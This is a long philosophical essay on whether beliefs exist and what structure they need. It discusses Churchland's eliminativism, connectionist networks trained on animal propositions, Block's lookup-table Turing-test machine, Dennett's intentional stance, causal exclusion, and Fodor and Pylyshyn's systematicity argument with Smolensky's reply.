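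Churchland also finds the history of folk psychology discouraging. People once explained storms by the anger of the wind and sea, but they have since stopped applying folk psychology to almost everything except people and the higher animals. He thinks we explain even their behaviour hardly better than Sophocles did. Meanwhile physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience have grown into a single account of human beings, in which beliefs and desires have no place.

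Some of these complaints are weak. A theory of why people act as they do isn't false just because it doesn't explain sleep. People may have stopped attributing anger to the wind because it didn't help them predict storms, and kept attributing it to their neighbours because it helped them predict what their neighbours would do. Folk psychology has also developed somewhat. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (Egan 1995) cites research on how people explain their own successes and failures, which uses people's beliefs to explain part of a mental illness. In this research, psychologists argue that a person's susceptibility to depression depends partly on whether she blames her failures on luck or on her own character.

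The isolation from neuroscience is more serious, but it counts against beliefs only if they have to match something that neuroscientists will describe. Functionalists deny that they do, since they define a belief by what it does. Churchland replies by comparing them to alchemists, who explained the properties of metals by spirits, such as the spirit of mercury, which supposedly made things shiny and easy to melt. He imagines an alchemist who, faced with modern chemistry, insists that containing this spirit was only ever a functional state, a disposition to shine, melt and combine with certain other things, whatever the metal was made of. No chemist could refute this alchemist, and Churchland thinks functionalists are protecting beliefs in the same way.

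The comparison with alchemy is a fair warning, but it leaves out how well folk psychology predicts. Churchland himself says that whatever control alchemists had came more from the skills they learned as apprentices than from their theory. By contrast, someone's predictions of what her neighbour will do get worse if she ascribes the wrong beliefs to him.

A popular objection is that eliminativism refutes itself. If there are no beliefs, then Paul Churchland's statement that there are none expresses no belief, so it is meaningless and can't be true. He answers with an analogy from the philosopher Patricia Churchland. Suppose someone in the seventeenth century denied that living things contain a vital spirit. Her opponents could say that if she were right, she would have no vital spirit, so she would be dead and unable to claim anything. But this assumes the theory of life she rejects. The objection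 to eliminativism similarly assumes that a statement gets its meaning from a belief behind it. The reply shows that eliminativism is not incoherent, though Churchland still needs another account of meaning.

### What a better theory would cost

Dennett calls Churchland's expectation a hunch. He grants that neuroscientists could in principle predict things that folk psychology misses, just as Brown, the gambler with the complicated rule, made fewer mistakes than Jones. A description of every neuron would leave nothing out, but like the bit map of a frame of dots, it would be too long for anyone to use in deciding whether a colleague will come to lunch. Dennett thinks people will ignore a call to give up beliefs for such a description, as they ignore radical eliminativists' calls to give up tables and chairs. He allows that someone may find a system that is both general and more useful than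 the intentional stance, and offers to discuss the odds with anyone who wants to bet on it.

Churchland had already imagined people who would avoid this problem. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain. Even if each carried only one bit a second, together they would carry at least 400,000 times as much information as spoken English, which he estimates at no more than 500 bits a second. He suggests that if surgeons could link two people's brains by a similar channel, the two might learn to coordinate as closely as the halves of one brain do, without needing sentences or having to calculate anything about neurons. But even if such people stopped ascribing beliefs to one another, they might still have them.

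The same gap between use and truth weakens Dennett's reply, because the effort a theory requires affects whether people will use it but not whether it is true. A sailor can navigate easily and reliably by imagining that the stars sit on a turning sphere, even though there is no sphere. Dennett can say that the sailor is tracking a real pattern in how the stars appear to move, and that a belief is like this pattern. Churchland and Fodor think a belief is more like the sphere, a hidden thing that people invoke to explain what they observe. So the reply about effort will persuade only someone who has already given up Fodor's condition.

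### Propositional modularity

Churchland was predicting what neuroscientists would find. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued instead that if human memory works like certain neural networks, there are no beliefs. They took no position on whether memory does work that way.

They did not think it was enough to show that folk psychology is mistaken. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but Copernicus did not show that there are no planets. Chemists did conclude that there is no phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, because nothing in the new chemistry was enough like it. To be eliminativists about belief, scientists would have to find that nothing in the new theory of memory is enough like a belief. Ramsey and colleagues therefore needed to say what folk psychology takes beliefs to be like.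 They call their answer propositional modularity, and it has three parts:

- Beliefs are functionally discrete, which means roughly that a person can gain or lose one while the rest stay the same.
- They are semantically interpretable, so that each has a content, such as that dogs have fur.
- They play a causal role in producing other beliefs and, eventually, behaviour.

For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice wants to send some e-mail and talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do both at her office. Either desire could cause her to go, but according to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense allows that only her desire to talk to the assistant did so this time.

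Beliefs can differ in the same way. Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have spent the night at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. He also knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. If he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have relied on what he knows about the hotel, or about the train, or both. Ramsey and colleagues think common sense assumes that there is usually a fact about which of these he relied on. A closed hotel and a cancelled train are quite different reasons for doubting the butler, so this assumption is more plausible than the idea that there must be a fact about whether Cynthia fetched a beer because of a belief about beer or one about Lucky Lager.

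### Two networks that learned about animals

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to judge sixteen propositions. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Cats have fins". The network had 16 input units, four hidden units between input and output, and one output unit. Each proposition had a code of sixteen digits, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. Here are three of the codes, with that of a proposition they used later, "Fish have eggs":

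| Proposition | Animal | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 |
| Fish have gills | 11110000 | 00000011 |
| Fish have eggs | 11110000 | 11001000 |

Each digit 1 switches on an input unit. A hidden unit multiplies every input by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and adds a number of its own called a bias. It then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. If *x* stands for the inputs, *w* for the weights, *b* for the bias and *s* for the squeezing, the activation of hidden unit *j* is

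*h*ⱼ = *s*(*w*₁ⱼ*x*₁ + *w*₂ⱼ*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₆ⱼ*x*₁₆ + *b*ⱼ)

The output unit does the same with the four hidden activations. An output near 1 means "true", and an output near 0 means "false". The training procedure, back-propagation, repeatedly adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the network's errors. Ramsey and colleagues stopped the training when every true proposition produced an output above 0.9 and every false one an output below 0.1. The trained network also gave the right answers for two propositions that were not in its training set, classifying "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false.

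In this network, information about any one proposition is spread over most of the weights. Every unit is connected to every unit in the next layer, and the network has 73 adjustable numbers (68 weights and five biases). "Dogs have fur" switches on eight input units, so the answer depends on the 32 weights leading from them and the nine weights and biases in the later layers, or 41 numbers in all. Of these, 33 also affect the answer about whether cats have fur, and 25 affect the answer about whether fish have gills.

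An older kind of model, the semantic network, gives each proposition its own node. When such a model answers a question, activation spreads through only some of the nodes, so a researcher can see which propositions it used. Network A has no separate node for each proposition. Training on the propositions that dogs have legs and that cats have paws shaped the same weights, and those weights act together, so a researcher can't trace the network's judgment that cats have legs to one of these propositions rather than the other. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one particular proposition helped to cause an output.

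They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, adding a proposition means adding one node and its links. But Network B differed from Network A in many places, and no identifiable part of the difference stood for the new proposition. Fodor suggested another way to make the point. Folk psychology treats everyone who believes that dogs have fur as alike in a way that matters for prediction. Countless networks could store the information that dogs have fur, but they need not share any feature that a researcher could describe in terms of weights and units.

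### Where the argument can fail

Egan sets out the argument in steps. With a last step added for the claim about existence, it goes roughly like this:

1. These networks have no distinct parts that represent single propositions.
2. So the representation of a single proposition plays no causal role in what they compute.
3. Folk psychology says that single beliefs do play causal roles.
4. So if human memory works like these networks, folk psychology is false.
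5. It would then be so far from the truth that there are no beliefs.

The claim about distinct parts is open to doubt. Some critics pointed out that a word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory and still delete that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues concede that their networks might have some hidden organization of this kind, and that finding it would seriously undermine their argument, but they think the critic has to show that it is likely.

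The codes show that someone could have added "Fish have eggs" to Network A much more neatly. None of the original sixteen propositions switches on the ninth or tenth input unit, so the eight weights from those units do not affect the original answers. One could adjust these weights until "Fish have eggs" produced exactly the same hidden activations as "Fish have gills". The network would then classify it as true, and its other sixteen answers would not change. This adjustment works because the feature "eggs" has two input units to itself, and it would also affect the network's output for "Dogs have eggs". Still, the possibility of making it means that the contrast between Network A and Network B is poor evidence, because separate training runs can produce very different weights even from the same propositions. Egan cites another simple network, by Forster and Saidel, in which one can add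 or delete a single representation even though it is spread over many units.

A network's representation of a proposition could have effects even if no part of the network stands for that proposition alone. Egan points out that a cause can be spread out, and compares a belief to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists treat the gene as a single thing with its own effect. Its chemical structure may not count as a single thing in biochemistry, but nobody concludes from this that the gene does nothing.

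In a network, the distinct states might be patterns across several units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12 (presumably percentages), which fix a point in a four-dimensional space. Some critics proposed that this point is the belief. Ramsey and colleagues reply that a standing belief lasts, whereas an activation pattern disappears as soon as the network processes another input. The critics could say that a lasting belief is a disposition to produce the pattern. The reply is that these dispositions all depend on the same weights, so nobody can say that one was active while another was idle.

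Egan sees no reason why lasting beliefs and passing thoughts must be the same kind of state. Activation patterns could explain what someone is thinking now, and the weights could explain her lasting beliefs. Fodor's theory makes a similar distinction, since it requires an explicit symbol only for a thought that takes part in a mental process.

This answer works well for passing thoughts but leaves Clouseau's case open. The gene counts as a separate cause because people with and without it differ in a predictable way. A spread-out belief would need to pass a similar test. For example, an experimenter might remove a network's information about the hotel, leave its information about the train alone, and see whether the network still concluded that the butler was lying. Network A can't show whether this is possible, because it judges one proposition at a time and never infers one from another.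 Researchers have since looked for separable states in far larger networks.

Egan also argues that folk psychology is committed to beliefs being internal states with contents and effects, but not to any account of the machinery behind them. Children of six or seven can ascribe beliefs competently without any theory of how the mind stores information. Adults mostly agree on who believes what, even though few could say what a belief consists of, and it would make no difference to them if beliefs consisted of some mysterious soul-stuff. She thinks folk psychology could be false only if something fantastic were true, such as outsiders controlling most people's bodies remotely.

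She is right that the common-sense view of belief includes nothing about weights and symbols. But she accepts something like propositional modularity as a description of beliefs, so she also needs there to be a fact about which desire took Alice to her office. People can often tell which desire it was without looking inside anyone's head. Suppose a colleague phones Alice on her way there to say that her assistant is ill. If Alice turns back, even though she could still have sent her e-mail from the office, she was probably going to see the assistant. This evidence is about what Alice would do in slightly different circumstances, and the behavior of a network without separate parts might vary in the same way. Where the two desires would not lead to different behavior, the common-sense view probably doesn't require an answer.

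Dennett would drop the requirement that beliefs have matching inner states, so people with memories like Network A could still have beliefs. This avoids the eliminativist conclusion, but Dennett must accept that when two of someone's beliefs would each have led to the same action, her pattern of behaviour may not determine which one did.

The last step, from the falsity of folk psychology to the absence of beliefs, is the weakest. The philosopher William Lycan was willing to give up large parts of the everyday theory and still say that "belief" refers to some inner state that carries information. Ramsey and colleagues object that one could save phlogiston in the same way, by saying that it was really oxygen and that people had been very wrong about it. They admit that nobody has a general rule for such cases, so the decision is a judgement call. Yet they describe Network A as having stored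 information about whether dogs have fur, and the network uses that information to give the right answer, which is much of what people expect of a belief. Oxygen is a poorer match for phlogiston, since phlogiston was supposed to leave a burning object and oxygen combines with it. If human memory were like Network A, folk psychology would seem closer to Ptolemy's astronomy, which was wrong about planets that do exist, than to the theory of phlogiston.

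Fodor could accept the whole argument and conclude that, since people do have beliefs, their memories do not work like these networks. Ramsey and colleagues expected him and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn to welcome it for this reason. Other critics also doubted that the networks were good models of memory. Dennett was among those who doubted that a network which could learn sixteen propositions could be scaled up to learn hundreds of thousands, though this doubt looks weaker now that language models answer questions about far more than that. Others objected that Henry can learn where the keys are by being told once, whereas Network A would need retraining. Ramsey and colleagues reply that such failures would not undermine their argument, because they claimed only that if the networks are accurate models of memory, there are no beliefs. That claim is of little interest if the models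 are wrong, but Fodor could not show that they were wrong merely by insisting that people have beliefs. He and Pylyshyn argued separately that such networks cannot explain why people who can think one thought can always think certain related ones.

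## Whether inner organisation matters when behaviour is the same

A person whose memory worked like Network A might behave exactly as other people do. If nothing in her memory stood for individual propositions, Fodor would have to deny that she believed anything, but Dennett would not. W. V. Quine, an American philosopher whose work Dennett draws on, compared people who speak the same language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, each with different twigs and branches inside. The question is whether behaving the right way is enough for having beliefs, whatever the inner organisation.

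### A machine that looks up its replies

Critics of behaviourism had long pointed out that people can hide what they believe, so a belief need not show in behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described the opposite case, a machine that behaves sensibly but, he thought, plainly has no thoughts. An ordinary pretender could not serve as his example, because it takes intelligence to pretend convincingly to be intelligent.

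The machine takes Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine for, say, an hour and tries to tell which is which. Beforehand, programmers write out every conversation that would fit into the hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints its fourth.

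Suppose the judge types that there is beer in the fridge, and ten minutes later asks where to find a drink. The machine prints "Try the fridge." An observer could have predicted this by ascribing to the machine a belief about the beer, but the machine did not work out the reply. A programmer had thought of it before the conversation began. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and adds in a note that it has no mental states at all.

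The programmers can save space by storing one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. If the judge had three turns and only three possible sentences at each, they would need 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 replies. With *N* possible sentences and *k* turns, they need

*N* + *N*² + … + *N*ᵏ

When *N* is large, nearly all of this total comes from the last term. Block sets *N* at 10¹⁵, which he admits is arbitrary, and allows 100 sentences in an hour. If the judge types half of them, the table needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. (Block's own figure of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ counts every string of 100 sentences, including those with silly replies.)

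In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) lets the judge type messages of up to 500 characters, made up mostly of common words. He estimates there are about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ such messages, so a table covering fifty turns would need more than 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ replies. (He gives 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, which seems to be a slip.) The observable universe has a volume of about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than a proton.

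Nobody will ever build Block's machine, but he thinks this doesn't matter, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a merely possible counterexample can refute such a claim. He doesn't say what thinking requires, but he argues that one can reject a definition without having a better one, as one could if a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive.

People sometimes withdraw praise when they learn how someone did something. Block's example is a man who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Block's lookup-table machine also copies clever people, but he says it would be just as unintelligent if its table had come into existence by a cosmic accident. He disqualifies it because its processing is so simple. He does not require processing like ours, and he would count Martians as intelligent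 even if their minds worked quite differently.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, finds fault with the machine's linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. This position requires a flaw in what the machine would print, and an obvious candidate is that its table runs out after an hour. Block answers that people's conversations also end, when they die, and that the programmers could make the table last as long as a typical life. He concedes that a person who never died, got bored or ran out of memory could perhaps go on indefinitely, whereas the table could not. But he says that describing such a person requires distinguishing among the mechanisms of her mind, which a behaviourist is not entitled to do.

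McDermott questions the intuition about the toaster. Suppose cognitive scientists one day write a program that models a human mind. Other software could automatically convert it into a table that gives the same replies, much as programmers speed up a calculation by storing results in advance. McDermott argues that if the original program had mental states, the table would too. He thinks people go wrong by looking for intelligence in the simple program that reads the table instead of in the table as a whole. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the conversion preserves the replies but may not preserve whatever made the original a thinker. A child who reads 56 off a printed multiplication table gives the same answer as one who works out 7 × 8, but neither the first child nor the table as a whole has multiplied.

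### A body run by remote control

Block's machine only types, but he argued that the idea extends to everything a person does. If a person's senses distinguished only a limited number of values, as a newspaper photograph consists of a limited number of dots, she could receive only finitely many sequences of stimuli in a given time. Programmers could in principle list a movement in response to each sequence.

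The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke used a case like this in *Sense and Content* (1983). He imagined a human-looking body that a computer on Mars controls by radio. The computer contains an enormous list of what a typical human would do, given any history and any present stimulation. If someone tells the body there is beer in the fridge, it will go there when a thirsty person would. Peacocke thought the body had no beliefs.

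Remote control doesn't by itself rule out belief. Suppose surgeons moved a woman's brain to a laboratory and linked it to her body by radio, as in a story by Dennett. She would still believe there was beer in the fridge. If a stranger operated her body instead, its actions would express the stranger's beliefs. Block compares such cases with a two-way radio, which produces sensible replies only because somebody at the other end hears the questions. Nobody hears the questions put to Block's machine, because its programmers finish their work before the judge starts asking.

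An observer who ascribes beliefs to a remote-controlled body may therefore be right about the beliefs but wrong about who has them. She could discover her mistake by jamming the signal and watching the body collapse. Dennett can say that the believer, if there is one, is the whole system, including whatever is at the other end of the link. In Peacocke's case, what is at the other end is a list, which raises the same problem as Block's machine.

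### What Dennett's answer concedes

Dennett commented on an early version of Block's paper at a conference in Cincinnati in 1978. According to Block, he proposed that a system that can reply sensibly is intelligent as long as it avoids a combinatorial explosion, in which every extra step multiplies the resources a task requires. The table fails this condition because each further exchange makes it *N* times larger.

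Block rightly replied that Dennett had conceded the main point, since the new condition concerns what happens inside the system. The table meets Dennett's definition of an intentional system, because an observer can predict its replies by ascribing beliefs to it. Dennett could still say that the table has beliefs but no intelligence, though it would then be unclear why having beliefs mattered much.

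But the condition requires only that a system keep information in a form it can reuse, which need not be an inner sentence. McDermott imagines a judge who types that his name is Pradeep and asks the machine to remember it. The table needs a separate copy of the rest of the conversation for Pradeep, Fred, Michio, and every other name the judge might have given. An ordinary program can store the name once and consult it whenever the judge asks. A stored name that affects many later replies is at least something like a mental representation, so this brings Dennett closer to Fodor, though not all the way to inner sentences, since a map or the weights of a network can also serve many purposes at once.

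Block also objects that if "avoiding" an explosion means never facing one, people may fail the test themselves, because human reasoning may only postpone the explosion for long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, a smaller table with some space-saving tricks might pass. McDermott replies that nobody has found tricks that would substantially reduce the numbers without also solving the hard problems of artificial intelligence.

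Block also described machines that avoid the explosion but that he thought still lacked intelligence. One predicts what a particular person would type next by calculating the path of every particle in her body. This is a weaker example than the table because the machine would contain a detailed counterpart of everything in her brain, and many people would therefore credit it with thoughts. Block himself calls it only "arguably" unintelligent.

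Wallace, who is sympathetic to Dennett, adds a requirement that is less tailored to Block's machine. He says that when the intentional stance works, we should be able to understand the lower-level mechanisms that make it work, and that make it fail under brain damage or LSD, for example. The stance works on Block's table because people who understood the conversations wrote them. So someone who accepts Dennett's patterns can still ask what produces a pattern before deciding whether the system that displays it has beliefs.

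### Whether a pattern can cause anything

When the woman on the couch gets up, her muscles contract because nerves have fired, and the nerves fired because of earlier events in her brain. Suppose those events were enough to make her move. If her belief about the beer is a pattern in what she does and would do, it isn't one of those events, and it seems to play no part in causing her to move. Philosophers call this the exclusion problem.

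The same worry arises for simpler dispositions. Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, describes the "causal basis" of a disposition, which for a fragile glass is the molecular structure that interacts with a blow to make the glass break. It can seem that this structure, rather than the fragility, causes the break, and that calling the glass fragile only describes how easily it breaks.

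Fodor seems to escape the problem by treating beliefs as things in the brain. Klempner thinks this was one of his main motives for positing inner sentences. She quotes his remark that if his wanting something isn't literally responsible for his reaching for it, "it's the end of the world". But she points out that he faces a version of the problem too. Being a sentence in the belief box is a matter of computational role, and an arrangement of neurons only realises that role. A critic can say that the neurons move the arm and the role adds nothing. Similar reasoning would imply that a flood never destroys a bridge, because the water molecules do. Wallace makes a parallel point about existence, arguing that if beliefs are unreal because they are patterns, then fluids are unreal too, and probably atoms.

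Dennett's "Free Lunch" sign suggests a better way to look for causes. Suppose a restaurant owner in New York tries four signs on similar days. She could expect results like these:

| Sign | Physical difference from the first sign | Difference in meaning | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Free Lunch" in red | None | None | Large |
| "Free Lunch" in blue | Colour | None | Large |
| "Lunch Costs Nothing" in red | Most of the letters | None | Large |
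| "Fresh Lunch" in red | A few letters | Considerable | Small |

"Fresh Lunch" is the odd one out because the other three signs give passers-by the same belief. Someone who described the signs only by their shapes and colours would have trouble explaining this, since "Fresh Lunch" looks more like the original than "Lunch Costs Nothing" does.

Dennett treats finding such a pattern as finding a causal power. The pattern alone is not enough to show this, since a falling barometer predicts a storm but does not cause it. But his test of changing variables rules out the barometer, because pushing the needle down does not bring on a storm.

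Interventionist accounts of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward did much to develop, build on this idea. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, and the intervention must affect Y only through X. Suppose the woman's roommate tells her, falsely, that he has finished the beer. If she believes him, she stays on the couch. She would also stay if he had left a note or sent a message, even though each would have affected her brain differently. Her action therefore depends on her belief but not on many of the finer differences between those brain states.

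A person's belief and her neurons can both be causes of what she does, because changing either can change what she does. Heating a gas makes it expand, although nobody can heat it while keeping the motion of every molecule the same. Similarly, a belief can affect behaviour even if no experiment can change it while keeping everything in the person's brain the same.

Dispositionalists face another difficulty. If someone's belief consists partly in being disposed to go to the fridge, it is hardly a discovery that changing the belief changes whether she goes. Dispositionalists have to answer that the belief also involves many other dispositions, such as what she would say and what would surprise her. An experimenter can therefore find out what she believes by asking her, before watching where she goes.

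If the judge types that the beer is now in the cellar, the later replies of Block's machine will change, just as a person's would. Changing what a system is told therefore doesn't distinguish a thinker from a lookup table, but changing something inside the system can reveal more. An engineer who edits one stored reply in the table changes only that reply. If a program stores the beer's location in a single place, editing that record changes every reply that depends on it. Two systems could be indistinguishable in conversation and still differ in this way.

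Fodor wanted to know about differences in inner organisation. Knowing that a belief makes a difference does not explain how something with a meaning can move a muscle, and he thought that symbols with shapes were the only available explanation. His demand for a mechanism is fair, and Dennett should accept it if Wallace is right about what the intentional stance needs. But storing each belief in a single location is only one possible mechanism, and a map would be another.

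### Two interpretations of Ella

Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, the gamblers who bet on dots by different rules, each interpreting a woman named Ella. They ascribe mostly the same beliefs and desires to her but treat different parts of her behaviour as noise. Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't.

Suppose that over the years they have made 1,000 predictions each, with these results:

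| | Jones right | Jones wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Brown right | 820 | 60 |
| Brown wrong | 60 | 60 |

Jones and Brown have each been right 880 times. Brown would like to keep his own successes and add the 60 cases in which only Jones was right, but he can do this only if something marks those cases in advance. Dennett thinks there might be no such mark, so that neither man could use the other's successes to improve his own interpretation. In that case, Dennett says, there are two equally real patterns in Ella's behaviour, and no deeper fact makes one of them her real beliefs.

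If Ella kills herself, Brown seems to have been right about her, but Dennett replies that Jones can count the suicide as one of the errors he expected to make, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether Ella would order steak or lobster. Jones would be wrong, however, if he could save his interpretation only by claiming, for instance, that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates. Dennett also accepts that the evidence would swing sharply towards Brown in the last moments. More detail might have shown earlier what was coming, but he thinks that using it would mean leaving the intentional stance for the design or physical stance.

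There may be no answer to whether Ella already intended to die a week before her final act. This is harder to accept about the act itself. If she acted deliberately, she intended to die by then, and Jones has to admit it.

Someone who means to kill herself will usually differ from someone who doesn't in other ways, such as what she tells a friend or whether she makes plans for the summer. If Brown and Jones disagree about whether a person means to kill herself, their interpretations will therefore tend to disagree about much else, and one is likely to fit her behaviour better. Dennett grants that this might happen in many cases and claims only that it need not happen in all of them.

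Davidson accepted that more than one interpretation of a person could be correct, but thought this harmless. Dennett quotes his comparison with temperature, which people can measure in Fahrenheit or Celsius without casting doubt on its reality. A simple rule converts one scale into the other:

*F* = 1.8*C* + 32

Davidson's comparison of interpretations to temperature scales works for two ways of reporting the same beliefs, but it does not cover the case Dennett describes, in which Brown's and Jones's interpretations lead to different predictions. A rule converts 0°C to 32°F, so both figures support the same prediction about whether a pond will freeze. No such rule converts Brown's interpretation into Jones's. If one thermometer showed that the pond would freeze and the other that it would not, nobody would say that they merely used different scales. Dennett counts Davidson as more of a realist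 than himself because Davidson's comparison leaves out such conflicting predictions.

Fodor's view implies that the disagreement between Brown and Jones could be settled. Ella intended a week earlier to kill herself only if her intention box then contained a sentence with that meaning, and an instrument that could read Mentalese would show whether it did. This fits the common conviction that there must have been a fact about what Ella had in mind, even if nobody could have known it. Anyone who might have helped her would find it hard to accept that observers may settle the question to suit themselves.

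But that conviction is weak evidence for inner sentences. People might hold it because they are used to cases in which the evidence eventually favours one side. Fodor's theory also gives a definite answer only if the sentences have definite meanings, and his account of how they get their meanings has serious problems.

Even looking inside a machine may not settle what it is doing. Dennett describes two people who agree on everything an artefact will do but interpret it as two different computers, so they disagree about which of its outputs are errors. A simpler case is a device that adds correctly but shows 0 whenever the total is above 99. One engineer may call this a fault in an adding machine, while another says the device is correctly computing a slightly different function. Fodor could reply that his symbols are physical structures, whose causes and effects researchers can study without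 first deciding what counts as an error. This would establish which structures Ella has, but not yet what they mean.

Dennett says that two interpretations could remain tied if Fodor's realism is not the right explanation of the pattern in people's behaviour. Fodor denies this condition, so Dennett cannot use the tie to refute him. Fodor also cannot refute Dennett by insisting that there must be a fact about Ella, because his reason for expecting one is his own theory.

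Evidence from inside the head could still favour Fodor. Suppose researchers found a state that was present in people who later did as Brown predicted, was absent in others, and explained what those people said and planned in the meantime. The researchers would have good reason to say that Brown had been right about Ella. Dennett could object that they had left the intentional stance to learn this, but that would not show that there was no fact to discover.

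## What human thought shows about inner structure

Nobody can yet tell what a person intends by examining their brain. But psychologists can learn about inner structure by studying which thoughts people can have, how fast they draw conclusions and where they go wrong. Fodor's best-known argument of this kind starts from an ordinary fact that may not seem to need explaining.

### The argument from systematicity

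Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, called this feature of thought systematicity. They introduced it with a comparison between speaking a language and memorising a phrase book. A tourist could learn the English for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker is in this position. (Vocabulary is different, since someone can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".)

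Grammar explains why speakers differ from the tourist. Suppose that in English a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence. If "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a transitive verb, this one rule produces four sentences:

- John loves the girl.
- The girl loves John.
- John loves John.
- The girl loves the girl.

Anyone who has mastered the rule can understand all four sentences. If each sentence were a single word without parts, understanding one would not help a person understand the others, just as understanding "rabbit" does not help with "tree".

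Fodor and Pylyshyn then made the same argument about thought. No one's mind consists of the ability to think 74 unrelated thoughts. The obvious explanation, they argued, is that the thought that John loves the girl and the thought that the girl loves John use representations with the same parts. They expected most animals to be systematic too. It would be odd to find a creature that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but never the one with the triangle larger than the square. They admitted that this was an empirical question but said they would bet on it.

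Linguists had earlier argued for inner structure on the grounds that people can in principle understand endlessly many sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this argument was sound, but their opponents could reply that human abilities are finite. They relied instead on the argument from systematicity, which needs only a few short sentences as evidence.

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought neural networks could not explain systematicity, and illustrated this with two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first writes symbols on a tape. Whenever "A&B" appears there, it copies out the part before the "&". The second is a simple network in which exciting the node for "A and B" excites the node for A. Both get the right answer. But on the tape, "A&B" contains "A", whereas the node for "A and B" doesn't contain the node for A, even if a researcher has labelled it "A&B" in a diagram. Someone could build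 such a network with a node for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John".

A network could represent a thought by switching on several nodes together, such as one for John as the lover, one for loving and one for Mary as the loved. Fodor and Pylyshyn showed that this breaks down with two thoughts at once. If someone believes that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, the active nodes are:

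{John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}

The same nodes would be active if she believed that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary, or that John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally. The designer could add a special node for being the one who loves Mary, another for being the one who hates Sally, and so on, but then the network would need about as many nodes as there are sentences.

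Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be wired up to work like the machine with the tape, but said that it would then be only an implementation of a symbol system. An ordinary digital computer is also a network of elements that switch one another on and off, and nobody concludes from this that its programs don't use symbols. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) describes the result as a "potentially devastating dilemma". A network that only associates representations without structure can't explain much of thought, but if its representations do have structure, we learn how the brain might run a language of thought and nothing new about thinking.

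### Structure without separate parts

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky tried to escape the dilemma by showing that a network's representations can have a structure unlike that of a written sentence. He assigned one list of numbers to each person or thing and another to each role, then combined the lists by multiplication.

A small example shows how this works. Let John be (1, 1) and Mary (1, −1). Let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of the loved one (1, −1). To make John the lover, multiply each of his numbers by each number of the role, which gives 1, 1, 1, 1. To make Mary the loved one, do the same with her numbers, which gives 1, −1, −1, 1. The activity of four units is the sum of the two lists:

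| Thought | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mary loves John | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

No unit here stands for John, but the network can still compute who the lover is. It multiplies units 1 and 2 by the two numbers for the lover role and averages the results, then does the same with units 3 and 4. For the first thought it gets (1, 1), which is John, and for the second (1, −1), which is Mary. Four units that can hold the first thought can also hold the second without any added parts.

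Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that John isn't present in the four numbers. The word "John" is on the page whenever the sentence "John loves Mary" is, but the list (1, 1) appears only after the network has extracted it, and they argued that what isn't there can't cause anything. However, replacing John with Bill would change the units' activity in a predictable way, and also change what the network did next. By the test Dennett applied to the "Free Lunch" sign, this makes John's place in the thought a cause.

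Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that nothing forces a network to use Smolensky's scheme. He had shown that networks can be systematic, but not why minds always are. As Aizawa pointed out, though, symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. A machine that reads symbols from a tape could follow a grammar that allows "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". To explain why people aren't like that, Fodor has to assume that their inner grammar treats all noun phrases alike, and Smolensky can make a similar assumption about the roles in his scheme.

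Fodor and Pylyshyn had a better objection to another of Smolensky's ideas, that a symbol's meaning shifts with its context. He had suggested, for instance, that a network would represent coffee differently in "can with coffee" and "man with coffee". Now suppose that someone reasons as follows:

1. Turtles are slower than rabbits.
2. Rabbits are slower than Ferraris.
3. So turtles are slower than Ferraris.

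The inference is valid only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. It isn't enough for the meanings to be similar in being transitive, because "furrier than" is transitive too, and nothing about speed follows from rabbits being furrier than Ferraris. So even a network needs some representations that stay the same when they recur in different thoughts.

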